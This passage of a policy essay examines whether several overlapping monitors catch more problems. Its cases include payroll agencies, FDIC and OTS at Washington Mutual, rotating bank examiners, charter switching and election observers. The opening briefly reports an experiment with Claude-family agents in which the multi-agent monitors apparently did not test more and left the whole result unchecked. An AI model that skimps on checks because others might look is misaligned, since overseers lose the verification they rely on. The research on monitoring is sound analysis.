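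The sepsis score counts only the cases caught, so a team could also raise it by treating more healthy patients. This may partly explain why the written specification, on its own, raised the score without making agents test more. The agents also had different parts to write, so they were more like agencies with separate jurisdictions, each doing its own job while nobody checks the whole result, than duplicate monitors. All five models belong to Anthropic's Claude family, and other companies' models may behave differently.

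### Giving each monitor a reason to look

The best-supported remedy is to evaluate each monitor on its own work. In the chemical-plant experiments, people who expected individual feedback worked as hard with a partner as they did alone. The volunteer's dilemma may explain this, because credit for its own discoveries offsets part of a monitor's cost of looking. If that credit covered half the cost for each payroll agency, three agencies would together miss about 7 percent of cheats instead of 19 percent.

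Evaluating monitors individually requires knowing what each one missed, and planted cases can provide that information. Airports already insert fake weapons into the X-ray images that baggage screeners inspect. The fake payroll records that could show whether agencies miss the same frauds would also show which agency had stopped looking. Such tests should be unannounced where possible. Bunn recommended mock attacks to measure how guards perform in forces of different sizes, but noted that guards know when an exercise is taking place, so the exercises are likely to miss shirking. He also wanted outsiders to design them, because a guard force is unlikely to take seriously the idea that its own members shirk.

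Keeping the first results secret until the second search is over, which capture-recapture requires anyway, also helps preserve the effort of the second search. But the second inspectors who could see marks on the mammograms made far fewer false alarms than people working alone. An agency that wants to find more cases should hide the first inspector's marks, while one that mainly wants to avoid false accusations might do better to show them.

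In the volunteer's dilemma, if a designated lead is certain to look, the other agencies have no reason to. The government can be sure of one search, but it loses the second and third searches it is paying for. A lead agency for wage fraud would therefore need to check that the tax office and the pension fund are still doing their share, and to look for companies that no agency covers. It would also need the power to act on what it finds, as the AI safety lead did when it changed other agents' work.

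A government could also use fewer checks. Two agencies that both check the payroll will catch more cheats than three that rely on each other to do it. Hospitals might benefit more from double-checking the doses that worry nurses than from requiring double checks on thousands of routine ones, although only a randomized trial could establish that.

Monitors need supervision, which becomes harder as their number grows. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, facilities stayed secure only when managers' capacity to control the guards grew with the guard force. The cost of adding an agency should therefore include the cost of checking whether it does its own monitoring.

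## What happens after one agency raises the alarm

Two payroll agencies together catch 84 of 100 cheating companies, but catching a company does not recover anyone's wages. Suppose that only the tax office can order a company to pay, and that it acts on one in three of the labor inspectorate's warnings about companies the tax office has already cleared. The inspectorate finds 24 cheating companies that the tax office missed, but only eight of them have to pay, so the second agency adds eight percentage points instead of 24.

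The true figure may be lower than one in three, because a warning about a company that the tax office has cleared implies that the tax office made a mistake, and its officials may not want to hear that.

### Washington Mutual's two regulators

Washington Mutual, a savings bank based in Seattle, failed on 25 September 2008 after years of risky home lending. It was the largest bank failure in US history. Its main regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), examined the bank and could order it to change. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insured the bank's deposits and could send in examiners as a backup. *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), by the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General, covers what each agency knew and did.

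The FDIC assigned one examiner to the bank full-time and graded its risk every quarter, from A (low) to E (serious). The grade slipped from B to between B and C in mid-2004. A year later, the FDIC warned in its quarterly report that the loans were riskier than the balance sheet suggested and could suffer in a downturn. The grade fell to C in mid-2007, D in early 2008 and E a few months later. The OTS, which used a scale from 1 (best) to 5, gave the bank a 2 until February 2008 and then a 3.

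FDIC's own grade had little effect even on what FDIC charged Washington Mutual for insurance. FDIC's regulations tied premiums to the OTS rating and the bank's capital, so Washington Mutual stayed in the best category until 2008. The bank paid no premiums from 2003 to 2006, when FDIC could not charge banks in that category. After that, a credit from Congress covered most of what the bank owed.

The FDIC also did not dispute the rating of 2. Its examiners thought the rating was correct because borrowers were still repaying their loans, and they left possible future losses to the FDIC's own grade. The inspectors general doubted that this was good enough for an insurer, which has to set its premiums before losses occur.

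To learn more, FDIC needed permission from OTS. A 2002 agreement between the bank regulators required FDIC to show that the bank was rated 3 or worse, was short of capital, or was deteriorating in some other way. The inspectors general called this circular, since FDIC had to prove that the risk was high before it could find out how high it was. OTS also assigned the rating that would have counted as proof. FDIC asked for access every year from 2005.

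| Year | How OTS responded |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Agreed, but kept FDIC out of a sister company that made subprime loans |
| 2006 | Refused, then two months later let FDIC's full-time examiner work at the bank while OTS's own team was there |
| 2007 | Agreed, but did not let FDIC see the files on home loans |
| 2008 | Agreed, but complained that nine examiners was a lot and told FDIC not to take an active part |

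In its 2006 refusal, OTS noted that FDIC had not disagreed with its findings. FDIC answered that it did not have to disagree to check. The loan files mattered because FDIC suspected OTS had not examined them thoroughly, and because the bank's lax lending standards turned out to be a major cause of its failure.

The agencies finally disagreed openly in 2008, when FDIC used a new model of future losses and estimated that the bank needed another $5 billion in capital. The first sign of the dispute is an email of 8 May, in which FDIC objected to OTS's planned rating of 3. FDIC wanted a 4. Under its protocol, such disputes went up one level at a time, from examiners to regional offices to Washington. FDIC sent OTS its written case on 11 August. On 8 September, FDIC's head of supervision took the matter to OTS headquarters, which replied that the regional offices should finish their discussion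 first. OTS changed the rating to 4 on 18 September, 19 weeks after the email and one week before the bank failed.

FDIC could have tried to act against the bank alone, but it would have had to send OTS a formal recommendation, wait 60 days, and then get approval from its own board, which included the director of OTS. If FDIC had started this process on 11 August, the wait would have ended two weeks after the bank failed. An emergency procedure avoided the wait but also needed the board's consent. FDIC officials thought it would be easier to persuade OTS to lower the bank's rating to 4, which under OTS guidance would normally lead to formal enforcement.

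OTS also knew about the problems. Its examiners had repeatedly criticized the bank's lending and controls, but OTS never took formal enforcement action. It relied largely on the bank to track its own progress on hundreds of findings. Because both regulators knew about the risky lending, a third agency with FDIC's limited powers would probably have made little difference. It is less certain whether earlier action would have saved the bank. The inspectors general were writing after the housing collapse, and FDIC's examiners told them that nobody could have predicted how suddenly it would come.

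Some of the conflict came from the agencies' different jobs. Former FDIC chairman William Isaac pointed out that the main regulator wants to help a weak bank recover, while the insurer wants to resolve its problems early, before the bank loses more value. FDIC's role as insurer gave it a good reason to look for future losses, but also made it easy for OTS to attribute FDIC's warnings to excessive caution.

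The inspectors general recommended that FDIC get access to large banks without first having to prove the banks were risky, and FDIC agreed to seek this. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators did little to halt reckless practices at WaMu* reported that the findings strengthened the arguments of OTS's critics. Congress was considering abolishing OTS, and did so later that year.

### The dissent over Iraq's aluminum tubes

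Objections to the CIA's view of Iraq's aluminum tubes got further than the FDIC's warnings. The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the intelligence agencies' joint report, recorded the dissent of the Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau. But its main text gave the view of most agencies that the tubes were compelling evidence of a revived nuclear program.

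The agencies that understood the tubes best were in the minority. When each agency's view counted equally, the Department of Energy, which had centrifuge experts, had no more weight than agencies without any.

The agreement also looked stronger than it was. The Department of Energy rejected the most important physical evidence but still counted toward the majority on the main question, because it believed that Iraq was restarting its nuclear program. Policymakers would have learned more by asking which agencies accepted each piece of evidence, and which of those had the expertise to assess it.

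The public received a weaker version of the dissent. An unclassified paper released a few days later acknowledged that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but it did not name their agencies, so readers could not tell that the doubters included the government's own centrifuge experts. By then the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had said on television that the tubes were really only suited to centrifuges.

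### Making an agency respond

A government can require an agency to consider what another agency knows when it makes a decision. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) describes several kinds of consultation in US law, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

| Kind of consultation | What the deciding agency must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Optional | Nothing, but it may ask for advice | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), when it registers a pesticide |
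| Mandatory | Consult before acting | Any federal agency whose project might harm an endangered species |
| Public response | Publish the other agency's comments and its own reply | EPA, when the Department of Agriculture comments on pesticide rules |
| Default position | Follow the advice unless it conflicts with the law | The federal energy commission, when it licenses hydroelectric dams |
| Concurrence | Obtain the other agency's consent | The Interior Department, when it makes rules on coal-mining waste |

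These categories can mislead. The endangered-species rule formally requires only consultation, but an agency that ignores the wildlife agencies' advice risks penalties and defeat in court, so in practice their advice is close to a veto.

Agencies also coordinate without an order from Congress. According to *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*, the average US law gives powers to almost three agencies, and most joint policymaking is voluntary. The most common tool is a written agreement, usually under ten pages, in which agencies divide tasks or promise to share information. Courts generally cannot enforce these agreements, and agencies may neglect them for years. In 2006, for example, nine federal agencies agreed to coordinate their permits for power lines, with the Department of Energy in the lead. Companies still had to go from one agency to the next, and three years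 later the agencies negotiated a new agreement with deadlines and a single shared record.

Joint rules bind agencies more tightly because the agencies issue them together, the public can comment on them, and courts can enforce them. But they are rare, making up about 4 percent of federal rules in 2010.

For warnings, a duty to respond seems the most useful of these tools. If OTS had had to answer FDIC's objections in writing within two weeks, their dispute might have reached Washington in June rather than September. The answer would have had to stay confidential, because news of the insurer's doubts about a bank could start a run on it. The effect of requiring concurrence depends on what needs consent. Requiring FDIC's consent for a good rating would have let either agency raise the alarm alone, while requiring both agencies' consent for enforcement would have let either one block it.

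The timing of consultation matters as much as its form. Before the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the government's ocean scientists raised environmental concerns about offshore drilling, but the agency that approved the drilling had apparently already made its decisions. Freeman and Rossi therefore recommend consulting early and continuously. They also recommend that someone above both agencies settle serious conflicts between them.

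Merging the agencies would not necessarily solve the problem. The Department of Homeland Security absorbed more than 40 agencies after 2001, but disputes continued over who should investigate drug trafficking. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) gives some support to mergers. In its formal model, one agency with two competing missions can do better than two agencies if the tasks need close coordination. But the model concerns how well agencies perform their tasks, and a merger would also remove an outside agency that could notice when the other was performing badly.

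Reformers can avoid some of this difficulty by treating overlap and coordination as separate choices. *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2019) examines the harm of confusing the two. FDIC and OTS already had overlapping responsibilities for Washington Mutual, but FDIC lacked access and a quick way to settle disagreements.

### Sharing evidence before conclusions

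Close cooperation can make agencies less likely to catch each other's mistakes. In 2009, EPA and the federal highway safety agency began writing a joint rule on car emissions and fuel economy. Their staff formed joint technical teams and examined each other's computer models, and the highway agency revised parts of its model after seeing EPA's research. Each agency kept its own model, but they adopted common inputs to reduce discrepancies. An error in a shared input would have affected both models, so the agencies would have been less likely to notice it.

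Freeman and Rossi concede that staff who work closely together may become less willing to challenge each other. They expect the opposite effect to be stronger, because each agency guards its own territory and can better see what the other is doing. That may be right for rules, which both agencies have to defend in public. But a monitor that has already heard its partner's verdict is in a weaker position to challenge it, like the hospital nurse who hears the dose before she checks it.

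The loss can still be worth accepting. Suppose the labor inspectorate and the tax office begin to confer, and a quarter of their misses now have a common cause. The inspectorate then finds 21 of the cheats that the tax office missed, instead of 24. If the tax office used to act on a third of the inspectorate's warnings, conferring increases the number of cheats who pay as long as the tax office now acts on more than 38 percent. If half of their misses have a common cause, the inspectorate finds only 16, and the tax office would have to act on more than 50 percent for conferring to help.

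Agencies can avoid much of this loss by sharing raw evidence as soon as they have it and withholding their conclusions until each has written down its own. At Washington Mutual, the FDIC had OTS's conclusions but not the loan files, which was the worst combination for an independent check because the FDIC could not test whether OTS was right.

### Blame and burden

When two agencies share a task, each can say that the other should have acted. Freeman and Rossi note that members of Congress can benefit from this by taking credit for what goes well and blaming agencies they do not oversee for the rest. Shah (2019) argues in *Congress's Agency Coordination* that laws requiring coordination can also blur executive accountability and make agencies harder for the president to control. Some independence from the president may help an agency that monitors for problems, but someone still has to be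 responsible for acting on its warnings, and a law that requires agencies to cooperate may not specify who.

Repeat inspections also burden the companies being inspected. Among 10,000 companies, a second payroll inspection of each finds 24 more cheats, or one for every 417 inspections. If the tax office acts on only a third of the warnings, it takes 1,250 inspections to make one more cheat pay, and nearly all of them are of honest companies. The bank regulators' 2002 agreement was meant to limit this kind of burden by requiring FDIC to rely on OTS's work as far as possible. A right to recheck a random sample of loan files would have burdened the bank much less than a second full examination.

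In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) used data on Chinese public-private partnerships, in which private firms build or run public infrastructure under contract. Contractors had higher costs of complying with regulations where the bureaucracy was more redundant, and contracts with higher compliance costs were more likely to end early. Both results held after the researchers controlled for political and economic differences.

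Xiong and colleagues, though, use "redundancy" to mean posts that local governments create to suit the people they employ, rather than two monitors on one task. These extra offices then require more approvals. Any one of ten offices can hold up a contractor who needs ten approvals, whereas a second inspector may take only an afternoon of a company's time. Xiong and colleagues also found that burden rose only once redundancy had passed a certain level, so their results are a better argument against adding many approvals than against having a second monitor. They did not assign redundancy at random, so places with bloated bureaucracies may have had other problems that drove contractors away.

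### Overlap that nobody planned

Most overlap among US agencies did not come from a plan to catch more problems. Doran blames much of it on congressional committees, which also have procedural powers to protect their programs, including blocking floor amendments and dominating the negotiations between the House and the Senate over a bill's final text. A majority that wanted to remove a duplicate program might never get the chance. Doran does not claim that committees explain all redundancy, and Freeman and Rossi add other sources, including court rulings and compromises between lawmakers who trust different agencies. EPA and the highway agency came to share responsibility for cars partly because the Supreme Court decided in 2007 that an older law let EPA regulate greenhouse gases.

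Unplanned overlap can still improve detection, and it may produce more independent monitors than a plan would. Agencies that answer to different committees tend to have separate budgets, laws and staff, and each can take a warning to its own committee if the other agency ignores it. The highway agency improved its model with research from an agency that had no role in regulating greenhouse gases from cars until the Court's decision.

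But committees have little reason to put a second monitor where misses are most likely or most harmful. Before the 2008 crisis, five federal agencies regulated different parts of the financial industry. Critics complained that the agencies duplicated each other's work and that some nonbank financial companies escaped regulation altogether. Nobody had compared the value of adding another bank examiner with the value of assigning a first examiner to those companies.

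Doran would prefer to let several committees keep designing programs for the same goal but make it harder for all of those programs to go into operation. This would preserve competing ideas and save money on running programs. It suits job training or farm subsidies better than monitoring, which benefits from having two agencies actually look. When monitors already overlap by accident, it would probably be cheaper to keep both and decide in advance who must answer a warning, how quickly, and who settles disagreements between them.

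## Whether several monitors are harder to capture

A rule about who must answer a warning does no good if the monitor has agreed not to give one. A captured monitor serves the interests of those it is meant to watch. A company can capture a monitor by bribing it, offering its staff future jobs, or making life easier for inspectors who don't cause trouble. Several monitors may be harder to capture than one, because the company has to win over all of them.

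### The price of silence

Suppose that hiding a problem is worth 100 to a company, and that each monitor would gain 40 in money or reputation by exposing it. Each monitor will keep quiet only if paid at least 40. The company can pay 40 to silence one monitor, or 80 to silence two, and still profit. Silencing three would cost 120, which is more than the secret is worth, so adding a third monitor makes capture unprofitable.

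Even if only the first monitor to speak gets any credit, each can ask for the full 40 to keep quiet, because it would get all the credit by speaking once the other two have agreed to stay silent. The last to agree might ask for more than 40, since its refusal would make the other two payments worthless.

A government could get the same result from a single monitor by raising the reward for exposing a problem above 100. But a reward that large would also give the monitor more reason to accuse honest companies.

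The calculation assumes that each monitor can see the problem and prove it alone. Monitors that often miss things are cheaper to silence. A payroll agency that catches 60 percent of cheats can expect to gain only 24 (60 percent of 40) by looking, so a company could pay it 24 in advance not to look. Silencing four such agencies costs 96, and a fifth agency makes capture unprofitable. The company could instead wait and pay only the agencies that find something. It would run out of money only if at least three found something, which happens 21.6 percent of the time with three agencies and 68 percent with five.

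The monitors must also have no common superior whom the company could pay instead, and they must not collude. If only the first to report the problem gets the credit, three monitors that negotiate together would gain only 40 in total by exposing it, so they might all keep quiet for a joint payment of 41.

### Dividing the evidence between regulators

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) presents a formal model of a related idea. In the model, a government regulates a firm that knows its own costs better than the government does and can profit by hiding them. Regulators sometimes discover part of the truth, and because they are self-interested, they may offer to hide it in exchange for a share of the firm's profit. To prevent this, the government has to pay a regulator at least as much for reporting the truth as the firm would pay for hiding it.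 Economists call this requirement a collusion-proofness constraint.

Laffont and Martimort found that the government may do better to divide monitoring among several regulators, each of whom learns about only one part of the firm's activity. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a firm has two facts to hide. Hiding both is worth 100 to the firm, but once one is public, hiding the other is worth only 30. A single regulator who knows both facts could sell its silence for up to 100, so the government would have to pay it 100 to report them.

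Now suppose two regulators know one fact each, and neither knows what the other has found. If one reports, the other's silence is worth only 30 to the firm. A regulator that wants to be sure the firm will accept its offer therefore cannot ask for more than 30. The government can keep both honest by paying each slightly more than 30, or a little over 60 in total.

The result holds only if regulators make such "safe" offers, which the firm would accept whatever its circumstances. A bolder regulator could ask for 70, the value to the firm of that regulator's silence if the other fact stays hidden, and report the firm if it refused. If the government pays a fixed reward for each report, it would then have to offer each regulator 70. Keeping both honest would cost 140, more than with a single regulator.

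The model is also not quite an argument for redundancy, because each regulator watches a different part of the firm and none can catch what another misses. An earlier model by Martimort is closer to duplication. As *The Regulation of Interdependent Markets* describes it, two agencies regulate one firm, which may lobby both, and this arrangement can improve social welfare. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, consider having one monitor inspect a firm before any accident and another investigate afterwards. They favor separate monitors where capture is a concern. That seems sensible, since an investigator from the same agency as the inspector might have to expose a colleague's mistake.

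### Bank examiners who take turns

These models take the set of monitors as given, but the watched party often has some say in who watches it. Adding monitors can then make detection less likely. Suppose agencies' detection probabilities are spread evenly between zero and 100 percent. An agency that the government picks at random will catch 50 percent of problems on average. The average falls to 33 percent if a company can choose the laxer of two agencies, and to 25 percent if it can choose the laxest of three.

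An American bank can get its charter, or license to operate, from the federal government or from a state. If it chooses a state, the state's regulator shares supervision with a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns examining most healthy state-chartered banks, with one examination every 12 or 18 months.

State and federal examiners take turns examining the same banks, and a bank cannot choose which comes next, so their ratings can be compared fairly. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses this rotation to compare the ratings they gave between 1996 and 2010. Both kinds of examiner apply the same rules and rate banks from 1 (best) to 5.

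| Change in rating | Share by federal examiners | Share by state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

State examiners thus reversed some of the federal downgrades when their turn came. The difference was largest for the rating of a bank's management, which leaves the most room for judgment. Banks also reported more bad loans, lower profits and more capital under federal examiners, and some of these changes began in the two quarters before those examiners arrived.

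Agarwal and colleagues found several signs that the state examiners were too lenient, rather than the federal examiners too strict. States whose examiners were more lenient than the federal ones had more bank failures, and their banks had repaid less of the government aid they received during the financial crisis. For individual banks, an increase of one standard deviation in the past gap between federal and state ratings predicted a 40 percent higher likelihood of becoming a "problem bank". This last result is a little circular, because the same agencies assign the ratings of 4 or 5 that define a problem bank. The failures are more convincing evidence, although Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show that leniency caused them.

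The start of the rotation provides another test. State-chartered banks had faced both examiners in every cycle, but a 1994 law encouraged the agencies to alternate to reduce the burden on banks. Agarwal and colleagues compared the affected banks with similar federally chartered ones, whose supervision had not changed in this way. After the rotation began, the state-chartered banks got better ratings, held slightly less capital and reported fewer bad loans. Each bank still had two monitors, but it now spent half its time under the more lenient one.

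Agarwal and colleagues found little sign that banks had bought this leniency. State examiners were no softer in states with more convictions of corrupt officials. They were stricter in states where more examiners later took jobs in finance, though one would expect them to be softer there if they were trying to please future employers. But Agarwal and colleagues also used these job moves as a measure of examiners' ability. If the hope of a job makes examiners softer and greater ability makes them stricter, the two effects could partly cancel out.

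A 2012 version of *Inconsistent Regulators* attributed some of the difference between states to capture by the industry. CSBS (2012), the association of state bank supervisors, commented on that version. The 2013 version examines the possible causes separately and reports no support for corruption as a cause.

The strongest explanation was concern for the local economy. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between its examiners and the federal ones was about 50 percent larger. State examiners were also more lenient where states spent less on training and had fewer experienced staff. The gap was about 30 percent larger for banks one standard deviation bigger. This may be because large banks employ more people, are harder to understand, or pay the state higher fees and can more easily leave.

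An examiner who is afraid of closing a local bank during a recession will go easy on it without being paid, so making bribes more expensive does not prevent this kind of leniency. A second examiner from the same state would probably have the same fear, but a federal examiner has less reason to worry about one town's jobs.

### Banks that switch regulators

A bank that dislikes its regulators can apply to switch between a federal and a state charter, and if it switches, it gets an entirely new set of examiners. Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, compared banks that switched with banks that stayed. Among federally chartered banks with a rating of 3, about a third of those that stayed got an upgrade at their next examination, and about two-thirds of those that switched did. Among state-chartered banks with the same rating, about a third of those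 that stayed and about half of those that switched got an upgrade.

Those figures could be misleading. Regulators are supposed to turn away unsound applicants, so the banks that switched may already have been healthier. Rezende therefore looked for switches that banks made for a reason unrelated to their condition. Regulators charge banks different fees, based mainly on size. He calculated what each bank would have paid under each charter based on size alone, and used the difference to estimate the effect of switching. The estimates imply that switching raises a bank's chance of a rating of 1 or 2 to almost 100 percent.

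An effect that large is hard to believe, and the estimate applies best to banks for which fees were decisive, many of them presumably small. But its direction is plausible, because banks that had switched failed more often than other banks with the same ratings, which suggests that their new ratings were too generous. Ratings improved after switches in both directions, so the explanation can't just be that one regulator was always softer. Rezende thinks that regulators may compete for banks by treating newcomers well. Most regulators depend on fees from the banks they supervise, so they lose money when a bank leaves.

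Colonial Bank changed regulators three times in about a decade. It came under the Federal Reserve in 1997, took a federal charter in 2003 and returned to a state charter in 2008. By then its federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), was preparing to downgrade it, and the OCC believed Colonial left for that reason. Colonial failed in 2009. The mortgage lender Countrywide had made a similar move in 2007, leaving the OCC and the Federal Reserve, which had become more critical of its lending, for the OTS, the main regulator of Washington Mutual.

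Being able to leave can also protect a bank from a bad regulator. In *Is Three a Crowd*, Rosen studied banks that switched between federal regulators. He found that banks changing their business strategy could improve their performance by switching. He also found evidence that some banks were getting away from examiners who put as little effort as possible into their work. This is a version of Niskanen's argument for rival bureaus, with the bank as the customer. But depositors and taxpayers are customers too, and they want a strict examiner even when a bank is hiding losses and wants a lenient one.

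In 2009 the bank regulators issued guidance meant to make switching charters less useful for escaping a bad rating. Under the guidance, a bank's rating should stay in place when it switches, and the new regulator should reject applicants that face serious enforcement action. Congress added requirements in 2010. Banks can still switch, and Alix (2026), in *Does Your Bank's Charter Align With Its Strategy*, quotes a banking lawyer who says more banks are considering a switch. He attributes this mostly to plans for growth rather than to a desire for an easier regulator.

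### Governments that invite several election observers

Governments have even more freedom in choosing who observes their elections. Most countries that are not established democracies now invite international observers, because a refusal would look suspicious. They can choose among more than 20 organizations and invite several at once. Each mission publishes its own verdict, and nobody has the authority to combine the verdicts.

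Kelley (2009) argues in *The More the Merrier* that when there are many monitoring organizations, one can act when politics prevents another from doing so. Missions that agree also make each other more believable. But the organizations have different standards, abilities and biases, and they sometimes contradict each other. Kelley also warns that a government that expects criticism from some organizations may "forum shop" for others.

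Daxecker and Schneider's *Election Monitoring* gives an example of each outcome. Three missions observed Peru's 2000 presidential election, and all condemned it. Large protests followed, and President Alberto Fujimori resigned and fled to Japan. Three missions also observed Kazakhstan's 2004 legislative election. Two European organizations reported serious irregularities, while the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics, found only minor shortcomings. On its website, the Kazakh election commission quoted the CIS at length and included only the favorable parts of the other two reports. No large protests followed, and the result stood.

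Some observers approve of almost every election, so their approval is weak evidence that an election was honest. In the data that Daxecker and Schneider used, the CIS had never criticized a problematic election, and the African Union had criticized fewer than 15 percent of the highly fraudulent ones. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 50 percent chance of fraud, and an observer approves 85 percent of fraudulent elections and every honest one. After hearing that this observer has approved the election, the voter should still think the chance of fraud is about 46 percent.

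Daxecker and Schneider examined 1,638 election rounds between 1980 and 2004. International missions observed 388 of them, and about 16 percent of those had a mixture of critical and lenient observers. Governments whose previous election had been fraudulent were about six percentage points more likely to have such a mixture, but past fraud had no clear link to inviting only critical observers. This fits the idea that governments with something to hide invite lenient observers to offset the critical ones.

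The evidence that this works was weaker. After fraudulent elections, protests were more likely if two or more critical organizations had observed the vote. With a mixture of critical and lenient organizations, the increase was smaller and not statistically significant. But the estimates were too imprecise to show that the two situations differ, and Daxecker and Schneider acknowledge that the results were less clear than they had expected.

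Morrison, Savun and colleagues (2023), in *Competing Verdicts*, examined what the missions concluded, not just which were present. Their main analysis covers 328 observed elections between 1990 and 2012 in countries that were not liberal democracies. They took the missions' verdicts from news reports, since few voters read the missions' own reports. They counted the missions as disagreeing when at least one approved of the election and at least one rejected it outright. They counted protests, clashes and similar events from the third to the thirtieth day after the vote.

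For an otherwise average election with two missions, their model predicts about 12 such events if both missions reject the election and fewer than two if one approves. The model accounts for how fair the election was, how much unrest preceded it, and whether there was a civil war. The result also held in comparisons within the same country, where disagreement was associated with about 80 percent fewer events.

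These predictions depend on very few elections. Judging from the summary statistics, observers rejected only about 32 elections outright, and another mission approved about 14 of those, so a few unusual cases could have had a large effect. A government with enough influence to obtain a friendly verdict may also be better at preventing protests. Morrison and colleagues controlled for media censorship, repression and other factors to try to account for this, but some of a government's influence is hard to measure.

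They also conducted an experiment in Turkey in December 2022, with 583 people recruited through Facebook. Participants read about an imaginary presidential election that one side wins by 1 percent. In the first version, observers from the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe and from the Organization of Turkic States both reject the election. In the second, one organization rejects it and the other calls it free and fair. Participants then rated their agreement with several statements on a five-point scale.

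| Statement | Effect of disagreement between observers (points) |
|---|---|
| The election was free and fair | +0.23 |
| The rightful candidate won | +0.22 |
| The losers would be right to protest | −0.34 |
| I would consider joining the protests | −0.34 |

The effects on support for protest are statistically clearer than those on the first two statements, but they are modest compared with the drop from 12 events to fewer than two. Still, a small change in many people's willingness to protest could decide whether a protest grows. Only 14 percent of the participants supported the governing party, so the results mostly concern opposition voters.

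The experiment randomly assigned the verdicts, so it avoids the problem that governments choose their observers. But it changed two things at once, because the second group read about one critical mission instead of two and also about a favorable one. A government that invites a friendly mission usually adds it to the critical ones rather than replacing one of them. A test of that effect would compare a single critical verdict with the same verdict plus a favorable one.

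Morrison and colleagues note that fewer protests may mean fewer deaths. But if protest is the main penalty for a stolen election, a second verdict that prevents protest also makes the first one less useful, because the government is punished less even though the critical observers detected the fraud just as well.

### The spread of friendly observers

Lenient organizations have since become more common. Morrison and colleagues found that when at least one mission criticized an election, another contradicted it 46 percent of the time after 1990 and 55 percent of the time after 2000. They cite a 2023 study in which Bush and colleagues documented a sharp rise in "zombie" monitors, low-quality groups that endorse flawed elections. Bush and colleagues also found that these groups are especially likely to observe elections in countries that have ties to Russia and belong to organizations of authoritarian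 states.

A few Western missions observed Azerbaijan's elections in 1998 and 2000. The government began to invite others, including the CIS, in 2003, and by 2013 it had more than 20 groups. Cambodia barred the main opposition party from its 2018 election. The European Union refused to observe the election, so the government invited members of right-wing populist parties from Europe and presented them to the press as "EU observers."

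Voters may not see through this, because they often know little about the observers. Research in Africa that Morrison and colleagues cite found that few citizens knew the names of the missions, and that many confused them with the officials who ran the election. Other voters may trust a regional organization more than a Western one. In an experiment in Tunisia, most people considered observers from the Arab League, all of whose members are autocracies, more credible than European ones. These findings contrast with some theoretical models, which suggest that inviting a disreputable observer should count against a government because it looks like an admission of weakness.

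### When more monitors help

Friendly monitors do the most harm when verdicts are decided by majority vote. Suppose three payroll agencies vote this way and catch 64.8 percent of cheats. If a company could add two agencies that clear everyone, it would be caught only if all three honest agencies accused it, which would happen for just 21.6 percent of cheats. If a single accusation were enough to start an investigation, the extra agencies would make no difference, and the three honest ones would still catch 93.6 percent.

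Kelley's later work gives some support for acting on a single accusation. For *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Kelley, 2012), she drew on data about 1,324 national elections from 1975 to 2004. She found many cases in which observers were too lenient and none in which they had invented fraud, and concluded that the most critical verdict is usually the most credible. Bolivia's 2019 election may be an exception, since critics accused the Organization of American States of rejecting it hastily, based on a faulty data analysis. A serious accusation is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it should not be treated as proof.

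Another approach is to weigh monitors by their record. Kelley classed organizations as high-quality if they had criticized at least half of the highly problematic elections they observed. Where such organizations were present, 61 percent of elections were acceptable and 35 percent led to a change of power. With only low-quality observers, the figures were 49 and 15 percent, about the same as with no observers (48 and 12 percent). This suggests that a government gains little credibility, or should gain little, from inviting observers who never object. It does not prove that good observers improve elections, because they may go where reform is already under way.

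It would be better still if the watched party could not choose its monitors. American merger law comes close to this. Laffont's *Multiregulation and Development* notes that the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private parties all have authority to contest a merger. Merging companies can't choose which of these will examine their plans, and a favorable opinion from a monitor they picked themselves would not take away anyone's right to sue. To be safe, they would have to satisfy every possible opponent, as the price of silence assumes.

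Election observers cannot get this kind of independence, because they need permission to enter the country. Critical organizations could refuse to observe elections that are certain to be unfair, to avoid lending them respectability. But Kelley points out that friendly observers would probably take their place, as they did in Cambodia. Regional organizations could pay small nongovernmental groups, which tend to criticize more freely, to observe elections in their member countries, but those groups might come to depend on the organizations that pay them.

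A government that monitors its own companies can assign the examiners, pay for them from general taxes rather than from fees that a company takes with it when it leaves, and make old ratings follow the company to a new regulator. It can also decide when the tougher monitor steps in. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that Europe's new system of bank supervision include triggers that let regulators from outside a country intervene, especially at large banks and in hard times, when local regulators are most tempted to wait.

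## Whether several monitors are harder to politicize

Politicization occurs when officeholders distort what a monitor looks for, finds or publishes. A government can choose a bank's examiners and stop the bank from replacing them, but nobody has the same power over the government. A president who dislikes the unemployment figures and can dismiss the official who publishes them doesn't need to bribe her.

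### Several monitors or one strong one

When there are several monitors, a government cannot silence them all by dismissing one official. Outsiders can also compare the monitors' results, so a government that falsifies its inflation rate has to explain why the rate is inconsistent with supermarket prices, wage settlements and provincial statistics.

A single authoritative body can have advantages that several small ones rarely get. A law can give it a clear mandate, a head with a fixed term, and the power to make businesses answer its questions. It can afford specialists, and contracts and laws can refer to its figures. An officeholder also has a harder time dismissing a figure that everybody uses. If there are five rival figures, he can quote the most flattering and call the rest opinions, much as some governments cite friendly election observers and dismiss the others.

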